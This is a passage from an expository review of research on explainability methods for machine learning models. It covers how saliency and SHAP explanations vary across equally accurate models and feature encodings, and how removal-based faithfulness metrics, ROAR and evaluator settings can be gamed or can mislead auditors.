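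*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated the effect. It also tested a scoring method, AXE, which rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones in every case, so the deception doesn't work against every way of checking an explanation.

### Equally accurate models, and nobody tampering

Because the data leave so much open, honest developers can also end up with different maps. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples. The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best in the pool. When two of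 these networks predicted the same class for the same input, their maps often highlighted different features. In the networks for tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap. The researchers warn that low overlap does not prove that two networks compute their answers differently. Part of the difference may come from gradient components that have no effect on real inputs.

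Even linear models, which have no hidden layers, can have similar accuracy but different explanations. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 classifiers that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. They differed in which patients they were trained on and in regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The most and least strongly regularised classifiers differed in average accuracy by 0.21 percentage points. The gene HMGCS2 ranked among the top 50 in 73 of 100 splits of the patients for the strongly regularised classifiers, but in none for the weakly regularised ones. Another gene, CCK, ranked among the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly regularised classifiers and 87 for the weakly regularised ones. The list of top genes therefore partly reflects the strength of the penalty, which a biologist could mistake for a finding about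 cancer.

Averaging over many models is a common remedy, but it did not help much here. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged over a conventional range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the reports. For 43 of the researchers, the list mixed the genes of strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any single model they had fitted, so part of the explanation did not correspond to any model.

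In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (October 2026), Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues varied how they measured the distance between two people's data, a choice researchers rarely report. From brain scans and recordings of brain activity, they built a table of correlations between brain regions for each person. Frobenius distance adds up the squared differences between two such tables entry by entry. Trace distance compares the tables by the overall patterns that best tell them apart. The team used the same type of classifier with each distance to separate patients from healthy people. To map how much each region affected the classifier's score, they suppressed one region at a time and recorded the change.

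| Data | AUC (Frobenius) | AUC (trace) | Correlation of importance rankings | Correlation of rankings by patient–control difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI, Alzheimer's disease | 0.825 | 0.826 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Functional MRI, autism | 0.709 | 0.718 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| EEG, Alzheimer's disease | 0.698 | 0.688 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last column matters most to a neurologist because it covers the regions whose importance differs most between patients and healthy people. In structural MRI, the two rankings agree only moderately, although the classifiers perform almost identically.

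But two models can perform equally well without giving the same answers. Amoroso and colleagues found that the two classifiers gave the same label to 95.3% of people in the structural MRI data and 86.7% in the functional MRI data. In the functional data, the classifiers therefore differed on about one person in eight, as well as in how they ranked brain regions. The structural MRI result is more informative because the rankings still differed even though the labels nearly always matched.

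### One model, two descriptions of the data

Even a single trained model can have two different saliency maps if someone encodes its inputs differently. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that gave identical outputs for the same digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients were the same, but their gradient-times-input maps differed. A white pixel, for example, has the value 1 in the first encoding and 0 in the second, so in the second it gets no attribution, however the network uses it.

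With tabular data, the way features are represented can also change the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income classifier fixed and grouped ages into 12 bins of equal width before computing the explanation. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and its SHAP value fell from 0.99 to 0.37. Merging some racial categories could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. Analysts often group ages and categories for ordinary reasons, so a lender who did it to hide discrimination would not look suspicious.

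In November 2026, Patel repeated the age experiment with better controls in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. LIME and SHAP both use random sampling, so Patel first measured how much each one's results vary between identical runs. SHAP's value for age changed by more than this noise under all six ways of binning age, but LIME's did so under only two. Between 45% and 94% of the 120 people had a large change in their SHAP value for age with no change in their predicted class. However, the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same.

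These results are consistent if drops as large as the one Hwang and colleagues illustrate are unusual, though the two studies also used different data and models. An auditor who only wants to know whether age is among the main factors would usually get the same answer with or without bins. But the answer might change for an auditor who compares the size of age's contribution with a legal or internal limit.

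Patel also qualifies the claim that the two models give the same answers. For SHAP, binning age is mathematically equivalent to keeping the original model and changing the applicant's age to the middle of its bin, then doing the same for everyone in the comparison group. The explanation is therefore accurate for an applicant of a slightly different age.

### Which explainers the theorem covers

Anders and colleagues prove their theorem for the gradient, gradient times input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation in ReLU networks. They support the result for Integrated Gradients with experiments, but prove it only for the simple case of a logistic model with data on a flat surface, like the loan example. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, and the evidence for those methods comes from Heo's and Slack's experiments.

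An explainer avoids the problem if it depends only on how the model behaves on real inputs. One version of SHAP comes close. It averages the model's output over real people who share the known features, rather than filling in missing features from other people. In the loan example, people with the same income also have the same tax, so the average never includes impossible applicants. Both models then get the same map: 0.9 for gender, 0.01 for income and 0.01 for tax. The drawback is that tax receives credit in the original model, even though that model gives it a weight of zero. Anders and colleagues propose a similar change to gradient maps, keeping only the part that lies along the manifold.

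Some maps would remain ambiguous even with data covering every possible input. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the raw scores for two classes are x₁ and 0 in one model, and x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂ in another. The two models give identical probabilities for every input, but the gradient of the first class's raw score is (1, 0) in the first model and (1, 5) in the second. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that raw-score gradients can be changed arbitrarily in this way while gradients of the training loss stay the same. Software conventionally uses the raw scores. Using probabilities, or the difference between two scores, removes this particular ambiguity without any drawback.

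### Do real data lie on a manifold?

The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth surface of low dimension. Nobody can observe such a surface directly, and estimates of its dimension vary. For images of the digit 1, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports values mostly between 8 and 15, but one method gives 85. The same method gives 26 for pictures of a sculpted face, where the true dimension is probably 3 because only the camera position and the lighting vary. Even 85 would be a small fraction of 784, so the disagreement changes the bound but doesn't overturn the argument.

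It also matters little if the data form several separate surfaces, because the argument applies to each in turn. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that image classes are disconnected from one another and differ in dimension. When a feature takes only isolated values, explanations can vary even more without changing the model's answers. Gender in the loan example takes only two values, so a curved model could have a slope of exactly zero at both and still score men and women 1.8 apart.

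Noise is a more serious problem. A camera adds a little random variation to every pixel, so strictly speaking, real photographs spread in all D directions, and the theorem's bound becomes 1, which is useless. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle physics paper, illustrates how the apparent dimension of a data set depends on scale. Points that look like a curve from far away spread into more dimensions up close.

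Noise in the data limits how much of a model's reliance on gender can be hidden, but modest noise still allows much of it to be hidden. Suppose the tax records in the loan example are off by 0.001 on the scale used here, through rounding or a small deduction. In the altered model, that error moves the score by 1, enough to approve a woman who paid slightly less tax than expected, so the deception visibly affects real decisions. With a multiplier of 10 instead of 1,000, the weights are 0.9, 4.1 and −10, and the same error moves the score by only 0.01. Gender's share of the weight is then 6% rather than 0.06%, which is still far below 90%.

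*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proves that a model's gradient lies mostly along the manifold if and only if the model responds less to small random noise off the manifold than to noise along it. So if a gradient map is made up mainly of off-manifold components, the model is unusually sensitive to unrealistic, off-manifold noise. An auditor can test for that sensitivity if they have a reasonable estimate of the manifold.

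Gradients that point partly off the data manifold would not prove tampering. Bordt and colleagues found that the gradients of untampered networks lie along the manifold more than chance would predict but far from completely, and that good test accuracy does not ensure that they do. Checking gradients against the manifold is also of little use for LIME and SHAP, since a model can behave normally close to the data and differently at the more distant inputs they use.

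## Can a faithfulness score rise when the explanations have not improved?

LIME and SHAP can mislead because they run the model on inputs unlike real data. Removal-based metrics, the most common scores for comparing explainers, have the same weakness. They delete the features an explanation highlights, or keep only those features, and record how the model's output changes. A score can therefore rise because the model responds differently to these altered inputs, even if its predictions and explanations for real inputs stay the same.

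### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, insertion and deletion

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a film review that reads "I like this movie. The acting is great." A classifier gives the review a 0.7 probability of being positive. An explainer highlights some of the words, and deleting them lowers the probability to 0.4. The explanation's comprehensiveness is the size of this drop, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A higher score is better, since deleting the words that the model relied on should lower its confidence.

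Sufficiency tests the highlighted words on their own. If they gave a probability of 0.6, sufficiency would be 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Write x for the input, e for the highlighted part, x∖e for the rest, and f for the probability of the class that the model predicts for x. Then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) used both scores in a benchmark of seven text data sets where people had marked the evidence for each label. It reversed the subtraction for sufficiency, so lower was better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reversed the sign again and kept the score between 0 and 1. From here on, higher is better for both scores.

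For images, researchers more often use deletion and insertion. Deletion works like the main score in the MRI benchmark. It removes pixels in order of importance and averages the class probability over the steps, so a lower score is better. If the probability were 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 at four steps, the deletion score would be 0.4. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image, adds pixels in the same order and averages the same way, so a higher score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) replaces the class probability with how often the answer flips, so a high deletion score is good and a high insertion score is bad.

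### What a model does with half a sentence

Removing "like" and "great" from the film review leaves "I this movie. The acting is." Nobody writes reviews like that, so training did not constrain how the classifier responds to it.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme example in which a developer trains a language model to rate single words as positive or negative, then removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder that never appeared in the training data. Every score then depends on the model's output for that placeholder. That output comes mostly from the random starting weights and the training settings, so two honest developers could get different scores.

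Hase and colleagues object that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data, when it partly reflects a random seed. Others usually describe the problem as being unable to tell whether the missing words or the strangeness of the input caused the drop in confidence. Hase and colleagues say there is no such ambiguity for a given trained model, because the evaluator replaced the words and the output changed.

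Adding the two scores together makes the problem clearer:

[f(e) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f(x∖e)] = f(e) − f(x∖e)

The combined score is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. For the film review, sufficiency can be at most 0.3 and comprehensiveness at most 0.7. But because f(x) cancels out, the combined score depends only on the model's outputs for two fragments of the review, not on its output for the full review.

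### The same explanations with a higher score

Hsia and colleagues took ordinary text classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model, and changed their responses to fragments but not to whole texts. The explanations, which consisted of the top 10% of words, also stayed the same. On Movies, the film-review data set in ERASER, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms) was 92.4 before and after the change.

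| Explainer | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Combined score before | Combined score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Attention maps use the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others in a language model. Random highlighting does not use the model at all, but its combined score of 0.77 is more than twice the 0.37 scored by LIME, the best of the ordinary explainers.

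Comprehensiveness rose much more than sufficiency because it had more room to rise. The original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average without the highlighted words. A long review usually contains plenty of other evidence, so even a perfect explanation that highlights a tenth of the words may get a low comprehensiveness score.

The published results for random highlighting are identical to two decimal places on Movies and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, which looks like a copying error. The pattern doesn't depend on those rows. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension data set, random highlighting reached 0.47 after the change, while the best ordinary explainer had 0.11 before it. Accuracy also dropped slightly on some data sets, with F1 falling by up to 1.1 points on MultiRC and 1.5 on FEVER, a fact-checking data set.

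The altered classifier does lose confidence when the highlighted words are missing, so its comprehensiveness score correctly describes how it treats fragments. But people use the score to decide which explanations better describe the model's decisions about real reviews, and neither those decisions nor the explanations changed.

Hsia's title refers to Goodhart's law, which Schuff and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hsia and colleagues argue against dismissing their result as cheating, because the purpose of a benchmark is to make people try to raise the score, and with a good benchmark, trying hard produces real progress. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for example, took real advances in computer vision. DeYoung and colleagues had already called their own scores a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was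 an open question.

Schuff and colleagues looked for Goodhart's law on the leaderboard for HotpotQA, a task in which systems answer questions from Wikipedia articles and point to the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by how well their answers and supporting sentences match human annotations. Crowdworkers rated ten of the submitted systems, and over successive 12-month windows the correlation between the leaderboard score and the crowdworkers' ratings fell from moderately positive to weak or negative. This is thin evidence, because each window contains only a few of the ten systems. It also concerns how useful explanations seem to people, not whether they are faithful.

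### Judging the words with a separate model

In some classifiers, one part selects a few words and another predicts the label from those words alone. If a developer trains the parts together, the selector can learn to encode the label in its choice of words. For example, it might pick out a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The classifier would be accurate, but its explanations would be worthless because the punctuation doesn't show what makes a review positive or negative.

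*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduces EVAL-X to detect explanations that encode the prediction in the choice of highlighted features. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator model on randomly masked inputs with their true labels, then gives it only the highlighted features and measures its accuracy and AUC. Because the evaluator isn't trained on the encoding, it should do much worse than the classifier on such explanations. Its training on masked inputs also means that partial inputs are not outside its training distribution.

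Hsia and colleagues produced explanations using only the classifier's predicted label, with no other information about how the classifier worked. The classifier was right on 92.5% of film reviews. Given ten highlighted words, the evaluator, EVAL-X, was right 83.7% of the time on average, a drop slightly smaller than the 10% that Hsia's team took as the sign of a code. With 100 words, it was right 92.4% of the time. EVAL-X did catch the one-word explanations, where it was right only 61.5% of the time.

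The result makes sense because EVAL-X measures how well the highlighted words predict the label, and words can predict it well even if the classifier ignored them. Such words may be enough for someone who wants evidence that a diagnosis is right, but an auditor needs to know what the classifier used.

### High scores for maps that people cannot read

In the film-review experiment, the explanations stayed the same. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces an explainer, SHAPE, whose maps score well but look like nonsense. SHAPE hides random parts of a photograph thousands of times and gives each pixel the average change in the model's output when that pixel is hidden. It closely follows RISE, an earlier explainer that averages the output when a pixel is visible. The table gives insertion first (higher is better)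 and deletion second (lower is better).

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.684 / 0.223 | 0.712 / 0.209 | 0.769 / 0.091 | 0.771 / 0.104 |
| ResNet101 | 0.687 / 0.174 | 0.701 / 0.166 | 0.788 / 0.150 | 0.844 / 0.088 |
| VGG16 | 0.614 / 0.118 | 0.642 / 0.134 | 0.755 / 0.099 | 0.731 / 0.101 |

SHAPE beats Grad-CAM on both scores for all three networks and roughly ties with RISE. Many of SHAPE's maps are splotches scattered over the picture, often away from the object. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the scores have failed and that evaluation needs measures that match human opinion.

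But the maps may be faithful and still look implausible. A network can rely on scattered patches of background, and an accurate map of that would look like splotches. If so, choosing metrics that agree with human opinion would make things worse, because they would give high scores to maps that look right. Convincing evidence can also score badly. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* found that the evidence people mark in a text does not necessarily have high sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

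SHAPE and the deletion metric do nearly the same thing, since both hide pixels and measure how the output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* notes that an explainer that directly measures the effect of zeroing features should in theory set the upper limit for performance on insertion and deletion. SHAPE's high scores therefore mostly confirm that it describes how the network responds to hidden pixels. A different kind of test is needed to show whether the same pixels matter in an unaltered photograph.

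In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) ran such a test on maps they had optimised directly for insertion. On ResNet50, these maps scored 0.849 and Grad-CAM's scored 0.563. For each photograph, the researchers then switched off the internal channels that contributed most to the original prediction, until the network's confidence had halved, and measured insertion again. Grad-CAM's maps kept 43% of their score, and the optimised maps kept 82%. Switching off the same number of random channels changed almost nothing. The optimised maps had mostly raised the network's confidence through channels it had not depended on when given the whole photograph.

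Starting from an all-black image instead of a photograph, the same optimisation still got ResNet50 to predict the requested class 97.1% of the time, presumably because the pattern of the mask was enough. So the metric failed in this case. An evaluator who also checked the deletion score might have become suspicious, because the optimised maps scored 0.207, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.139.

Nobody has run the channel test on SHAPE, but in that test RISE's maps kept only 38% of their insertion score, the lowest share among the methods in the main comparison. SHAPE is very similar to RISE, so I expect its maps to depend on the original channels too, which makes "faithful but implausible" the more likely interpretation.

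Zhang and McMillan say that the channel test can rank methods but can't certify any of them. They also say that switching off channels may put the network into an unnatural state, which would recreate the original problem inside the network. On a vision transformer, a version of the test gave 45% for the optimised maps and 47% for AttnLRP, an established explainer, so it couldn't tell them apart.

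### Retraining after removal

If the problem is that the model has never seen damaged inputs, one solution is to train a model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". In every training and test image, ROAR replaces the pixels that an explainer ranks as most important with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. ROAR rates an explainer more highly when accuracy falls further.

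Their strongest argument for retraining comes from an experiment that removed 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs at random. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained enough information to recover most of the lost accuracy, and the original network failed mainly because it couldn't handle their altered appearance.

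Retraining the model, as ROAR does, also changed which explainers seemed to work. Without retraining, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work, because accuracy fell sharply when the pixels they highlighted were removed. With retraining, all three did worse than a random ordering of pixels on three data sets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random.

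The maps explain the original network, but ROAR tests them by training a new one, a drawback that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. For the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, a correct map would highlight the tag. If ROAR then removes the tag from every picture, a new classifier can learn to recognise the horse instead. Accuracy may hardly fall, in which case the correct map gets a poor score. ROAR measures how much information about the label a new model can still learn from the data, whereas an auditor wants to know what the existing model uses.

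Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that this doesn't follow. In its example, each image has two pixels, both black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. The maps highlight the first pixel for half of the models and the second for the other half, so removing the highlighted pixel destroys the label information only half of the time. If every map instead highlights the first pixel, removal always destroys the label information. These new maps get the best possible ROAR score, although they contain no information about any model.

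Song and colleagues also tested this on real images. They blurred attribution maps, which can't add information about the model, and the average ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. That count includes very small improvements. Some of the blurred maps may also have been more accurate, since blurring can suppress noise and bring a map closer to the truth without adding information.

But clumping also improves the score of a random ordering, which contains no information about which pixels matter. With half of each bird photograph removed, retrained accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed one random rectangle. Scattered holes leave enough of the surrounding image to work out what was there, while a solid block can remove the whole bird.

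This casts some doubt on ROAR's best-known result, the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad over other methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Part of the lead may come from the shape of the two methods' maps. In Song's experiments, the smoothness of the maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods. Song and colleagues recommend reporting smoothness next to the score. A random ordering with clumps as large as those in the maps would be a fairer control than scattered random pixels.

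### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues keep a single model and change its training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. The model that will be used has therefore been trained on fragments. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average across six data sets. Unlike ROAR, this method can score a single explanation of a single prediction.

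However, the developer has to plan for this method before training the model. An auditor can't apply it to a model already in service, because retraining would produce a different model, which might have different reasons for its answers. The scores also describe a model that has learned to guess labels from fragments of text, and it may rely on words differently from a model that has only seen whole texts. Finally, the method protects better against accidentally inflated scores than against deliberate manipulation, because a developer who wants a high score controls the training.

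Researchers can optimise explanations for the score even when the fragments are familiar. Hase and colleagues compared LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods with trying random sets of words and keeping the best-scoring one. The only method that consistently beat this random search was a search procedure they had designed to maximise the score. It improved comprehensiveness by up to 17 points over the next best method. That improvement is useful if someone wants an explanation with high comprehensiveness, but it is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

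### Filling the gap with something realistic

An evaluator can also leave the model unchanged and make the altered input look realistic, for example by covering the source tag in the horse picture with plausible grass instead of a grey patch. The input is then close to the model's training data, so the model's response is less arbitrary. The score measures how the answer would change if that region had contained this particular replacement.

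Replacing the deleted part of an input can cause errors too. If a generative model fills the gap where a horse's head was with another horse's head, the classifier's confidence may not fall, even if the classifier relied heavily on the head. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) also cites Hase's warning that generated fillings can be unlike real data. Its method regenerates the whole input instead of filling a gap, and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of elements at random.

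ROAR can also penalise precise maps. If an explainer outlines a bird precisely, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. A retrained network can recognise the bird from the hole, so accuracy stays high and the map scores badly. ROAD, a 2022 successor, fills the missing pixels with simple estimates, partly to hide the shape of the hole, and does not retrain the network. But it still tended to give smoother maps better scores. When Song and colleagues blurred the maps, ROAD results improved in 78 of 81 comparisons.

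It is hard to judge how much realism helps, and the best recent evidence is about explainers rather than scores. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients follows a straight line through unrealistic, darkened versions of the image. Several newer explainers use generative models to find a more realistic path. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) compared two of these explainers with a straight-line path that starts from random noise and needs no generative model, using three image collections and two classifiers.

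| Path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, PixelDiT model | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Generative, diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Straight line from one noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average of straight lines from 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The realistic paths did not consistently help. Kavak and Wachinger also point out that DiffIG, another generative explainer, was guided by a reward trained on the same insertion and deletion score later used to test it. In the DiffIG paper's experiments, the method still reached 96% to 99% of the best score with this guidance switched off, so the generative components had contributed little.

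Kavak and Wachinger filled removed pixels with the average colour, and a score based on such unrealistic pictures could favour an explainer that starts from noise over one that uses realistic paths. However, the average over 16 noise images also did best on two tests that don't remove any pixels, one of whether the map changes when the explainer is asked about a different class and one of how often the highest-ranked pixels fall on the object. The study doesn't show whether realistic fillings would improve the scores themselves, because it never varied the filling.

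## How much of the result is decided by the evaluator's own settings?

An evaluator who removes pixels must replace them with something, and that choice can change which explainer ranks first. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three explainers on a small classifier of MNIST digits. They used a version of the deletion score, calculated as the area under the curve of the classifier's output, so lower was better. The classifier, the digits and the maps were the same in both columns of the table.

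| Explainer | Removed pixels become uniform noise | Removed pixels become blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation moves from last place to first when the evaluator switches from one replacement to the other. Researchers commonly use both replacements, and nobody can show that either is correct without known correct explanations to compare against.

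### The settings of a removal-based metric

Patch size is the number of pixels the evaluator removes at each step. Removing them one at a time means running the model 784 times for an image of a digit and about 50,000 times for a typical ImageNet photograph. It can also give odd results, because changing one or a few pixels can sometimes alter a prediction, whatever those pixels show. Large patches require fewer runs, but they give a coarse curve that makes explainers harder to tell apart.

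The replacement value is a poor choice when it resembles the original pixels. Black may be reasonable for photographs, but most of an MNIST image is already black, so blacking out the background changes nothing.

The evaluator then has to turn the curve into one number. Suppose a classifier's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0 as three patches are removed one by one, so the drops are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. One map gives the patches attributions of 6, 2 and 1, and another gives them 5, 4 and 0. Both maps rank the patches in the same order, so they produce the same curve and the same area under it. Another common score is the correlation between the attributions and the drops, which is 1 for the first map and 0.79 for the second.

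Evaluators also often normalise maps to put different explainers' attributions on a common scale. This affects scores that use the size of the attributions. It can affect the area under a curve only if it changes the order of the pixels, for instance by discarding minus signs.

### Eighteen defensible evaluations

Wickstrøm's team uses the term feasible set for the settings a competent researcher could defend. Their set contained three patch sizes, three replacements (uniform noise, Gaussian noise and blur) and normalisation on or off, giving 18 combinations. They used the area as the score throughout. If their normalisation only rescaled the maps, the 18 combinations amount to nine different evaluations.

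For each explainer, the team searched for the combination of settings that gave the best score on MNIST, FashionMNIST, ImageNet and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. These scores were 66% to 82% lower than with a standard choice of settings, which looks like a large improvement because lower scores are better.

Larger patches lower the score mostly because they give fewer removal steps. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so patches of 14, 28 and 56 pixels give 56, 28 and 14 steps. Some of the published MNIST scores are above 50, which means the team did not divide the area by the number of steps. A curve with fewer steps therefore gets a lower score than a curve of the same shape with more steps. Going from the standard 28-pixel patch to the largest reduces the number of intervals between points from 27 to 13, which multiplies the score by about 13/27, or 0.48.

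For layer-wise relevance propagation on MNIST, that alone lowers the score from 25.20 to about 12.1, three quarters of the fall to the best score of 7.86. By the same calculation, it accounts for 63% to 78% of the fall for every explainer and data set, assuming that the best scores all came from the largest patches. The rest of the fall is still considerable, but much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

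The team also looked for settings that favoured one explainer over the other two. When they tried to help Kernel SHAP on MNIST, all three scores fell to 0.48 times their original values, giving 9.72 for the gradient, 11.53 for Kernel SHAP and 12.07 for layer-wise relevance propagation. The gap between the gradient and Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.71 to 1.81 only because of this scaling, and the order stayed the same.

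Changes in the explainers' ranking are better evidence, because all three are then scored over the same number of steps. On PneumoniaMNIST, each explainer came first under some combination of settings. Layer-wise relevance propagation led under the standard settings. The gradient beat Kernel SHAP under one alternative (19.61 to 19.99), and Kernel SHAP beat the gradient under another (19.55 to 19.95). These two margins are small and have no error bars, so they may be noise. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, the gradient led under every combination for which the paper gives scores, including those meant to help the other explainers. Settings can therefore decide the winner on some data sets but perhaps not on others.

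An analyst who tries several settings and reports only the most favorable one can make any of several similar explainers look best. If three explainers are equally good and the winner under each of nine settings is random, a given explainer has a 97% chance of winning at least once. Real settings resemble one another, so the true chance is lower, but a reader who sees only the winning result cannot tell how many settings were tried.

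### Averaging the ranks

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the mean resilience rank as a remedy. The evaluator ranks the M explainers under every combination of settings in the feasible set, from 0 for the best to M − 1 for the worst, then divides each rank by M and averages over the combinations. With three explainers, the result ranges from 0 for one that always ranks first to 0.67 for one that always ranks last. An analyst gains little by searching for a combination that favors one explainer, because each combination has a weight of only 1/18 in the average.

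Across the four data sets, the average rank was 0.29 for layer-wise relevance propagation (standard deviation 0.14), 0.31 for Kernel SHAP (0.31) and 0.41 for the gradient (0.30). The ranks varied so widely between combinations that the difference between layer-wise relevance propagation and Kernel SHAP is not meaningful.

These ranks also conflict with the scores in the same paper. On FashionMNIST, layer-wise relevance propagation has an average rank of 0.33 with a standard deviation of zero, which would put it second under all 18 combinations. But under one of them it came last by a wide margin, with 43.80 against 37.36 and 31.83. The gradient has the worst average rank on FashionMNIST and ImageNet, even though it led there under every combination with published scores. The final ordering of the three explainers is therefore unreliable, though this isn't evidence against averaging ranks.

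Running all 18 combinations takes 21 times as many model runs as using the standard settings alone, or about 14,000 runs per ImageNet photograph for three explainers. Somebody also has to choose the feasible set, and Wickstrøm and colleagues admit that a badly chosen one may make manipulation easier.

The result also depends on which explainers are compared. Suppose A beats B under two settings out of three, so A has the better average rank. If C and D are added, and they do worse than both under the first two settings but land between B and A under the third, A's ranks become 0, 0 and 3, while B's are 1, 1 and 0 (0 is best). B now has the better average, though neither A's nor B's scores have changed. Someone who wanted B to win could therefore add weak competitors.

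### Choosing the metric

An evaluator who averages over every setting of one metric has still chosen that metric. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 data sets. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the output changes. The table gives mean scores for models of middling accuracy, on inputs that every model classified correctly.

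| Explainer | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 |

Faithfulness Estimate and Selectivity are both supposed to measure faithfulness. Feature Ablation clearly scores best on Faithfulness Estimate, but the three explainers score about the same on Selectivity, which works like the deletion score. Pereira and colleagues suspect that Feature Ablation does so well on Faithfulness Estimate because the two use nearly the same procedure, as SHAPE and the deletion score do.

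Metrics can also contradict each other, as in the example of the source tag and the rider. The proof by Shanklin and colleagues uses a four-feature model that readers can check by hand. With all four features present, the model's score is 20. Removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The score is 1 with only the first two features, 7 with only the second and third, and 6 with only the last two.

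They then scored three attribution maps on infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity, measured here by removing one feature at a time, is the average squared difference between the change in the model's score that a map predicts and the change that occurs. The sufficiency test keeps only the two features that each map ranks highest, and the comprehensiveness test deletes them.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
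|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | −19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | −13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | −14 | 19 |

Each map ranks first on one metric. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two metrics because the features interact. The first feature matters a great deal when the other three are present, but the first and second features together produce almost none of the score.

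### What a faithfulness metric consists of

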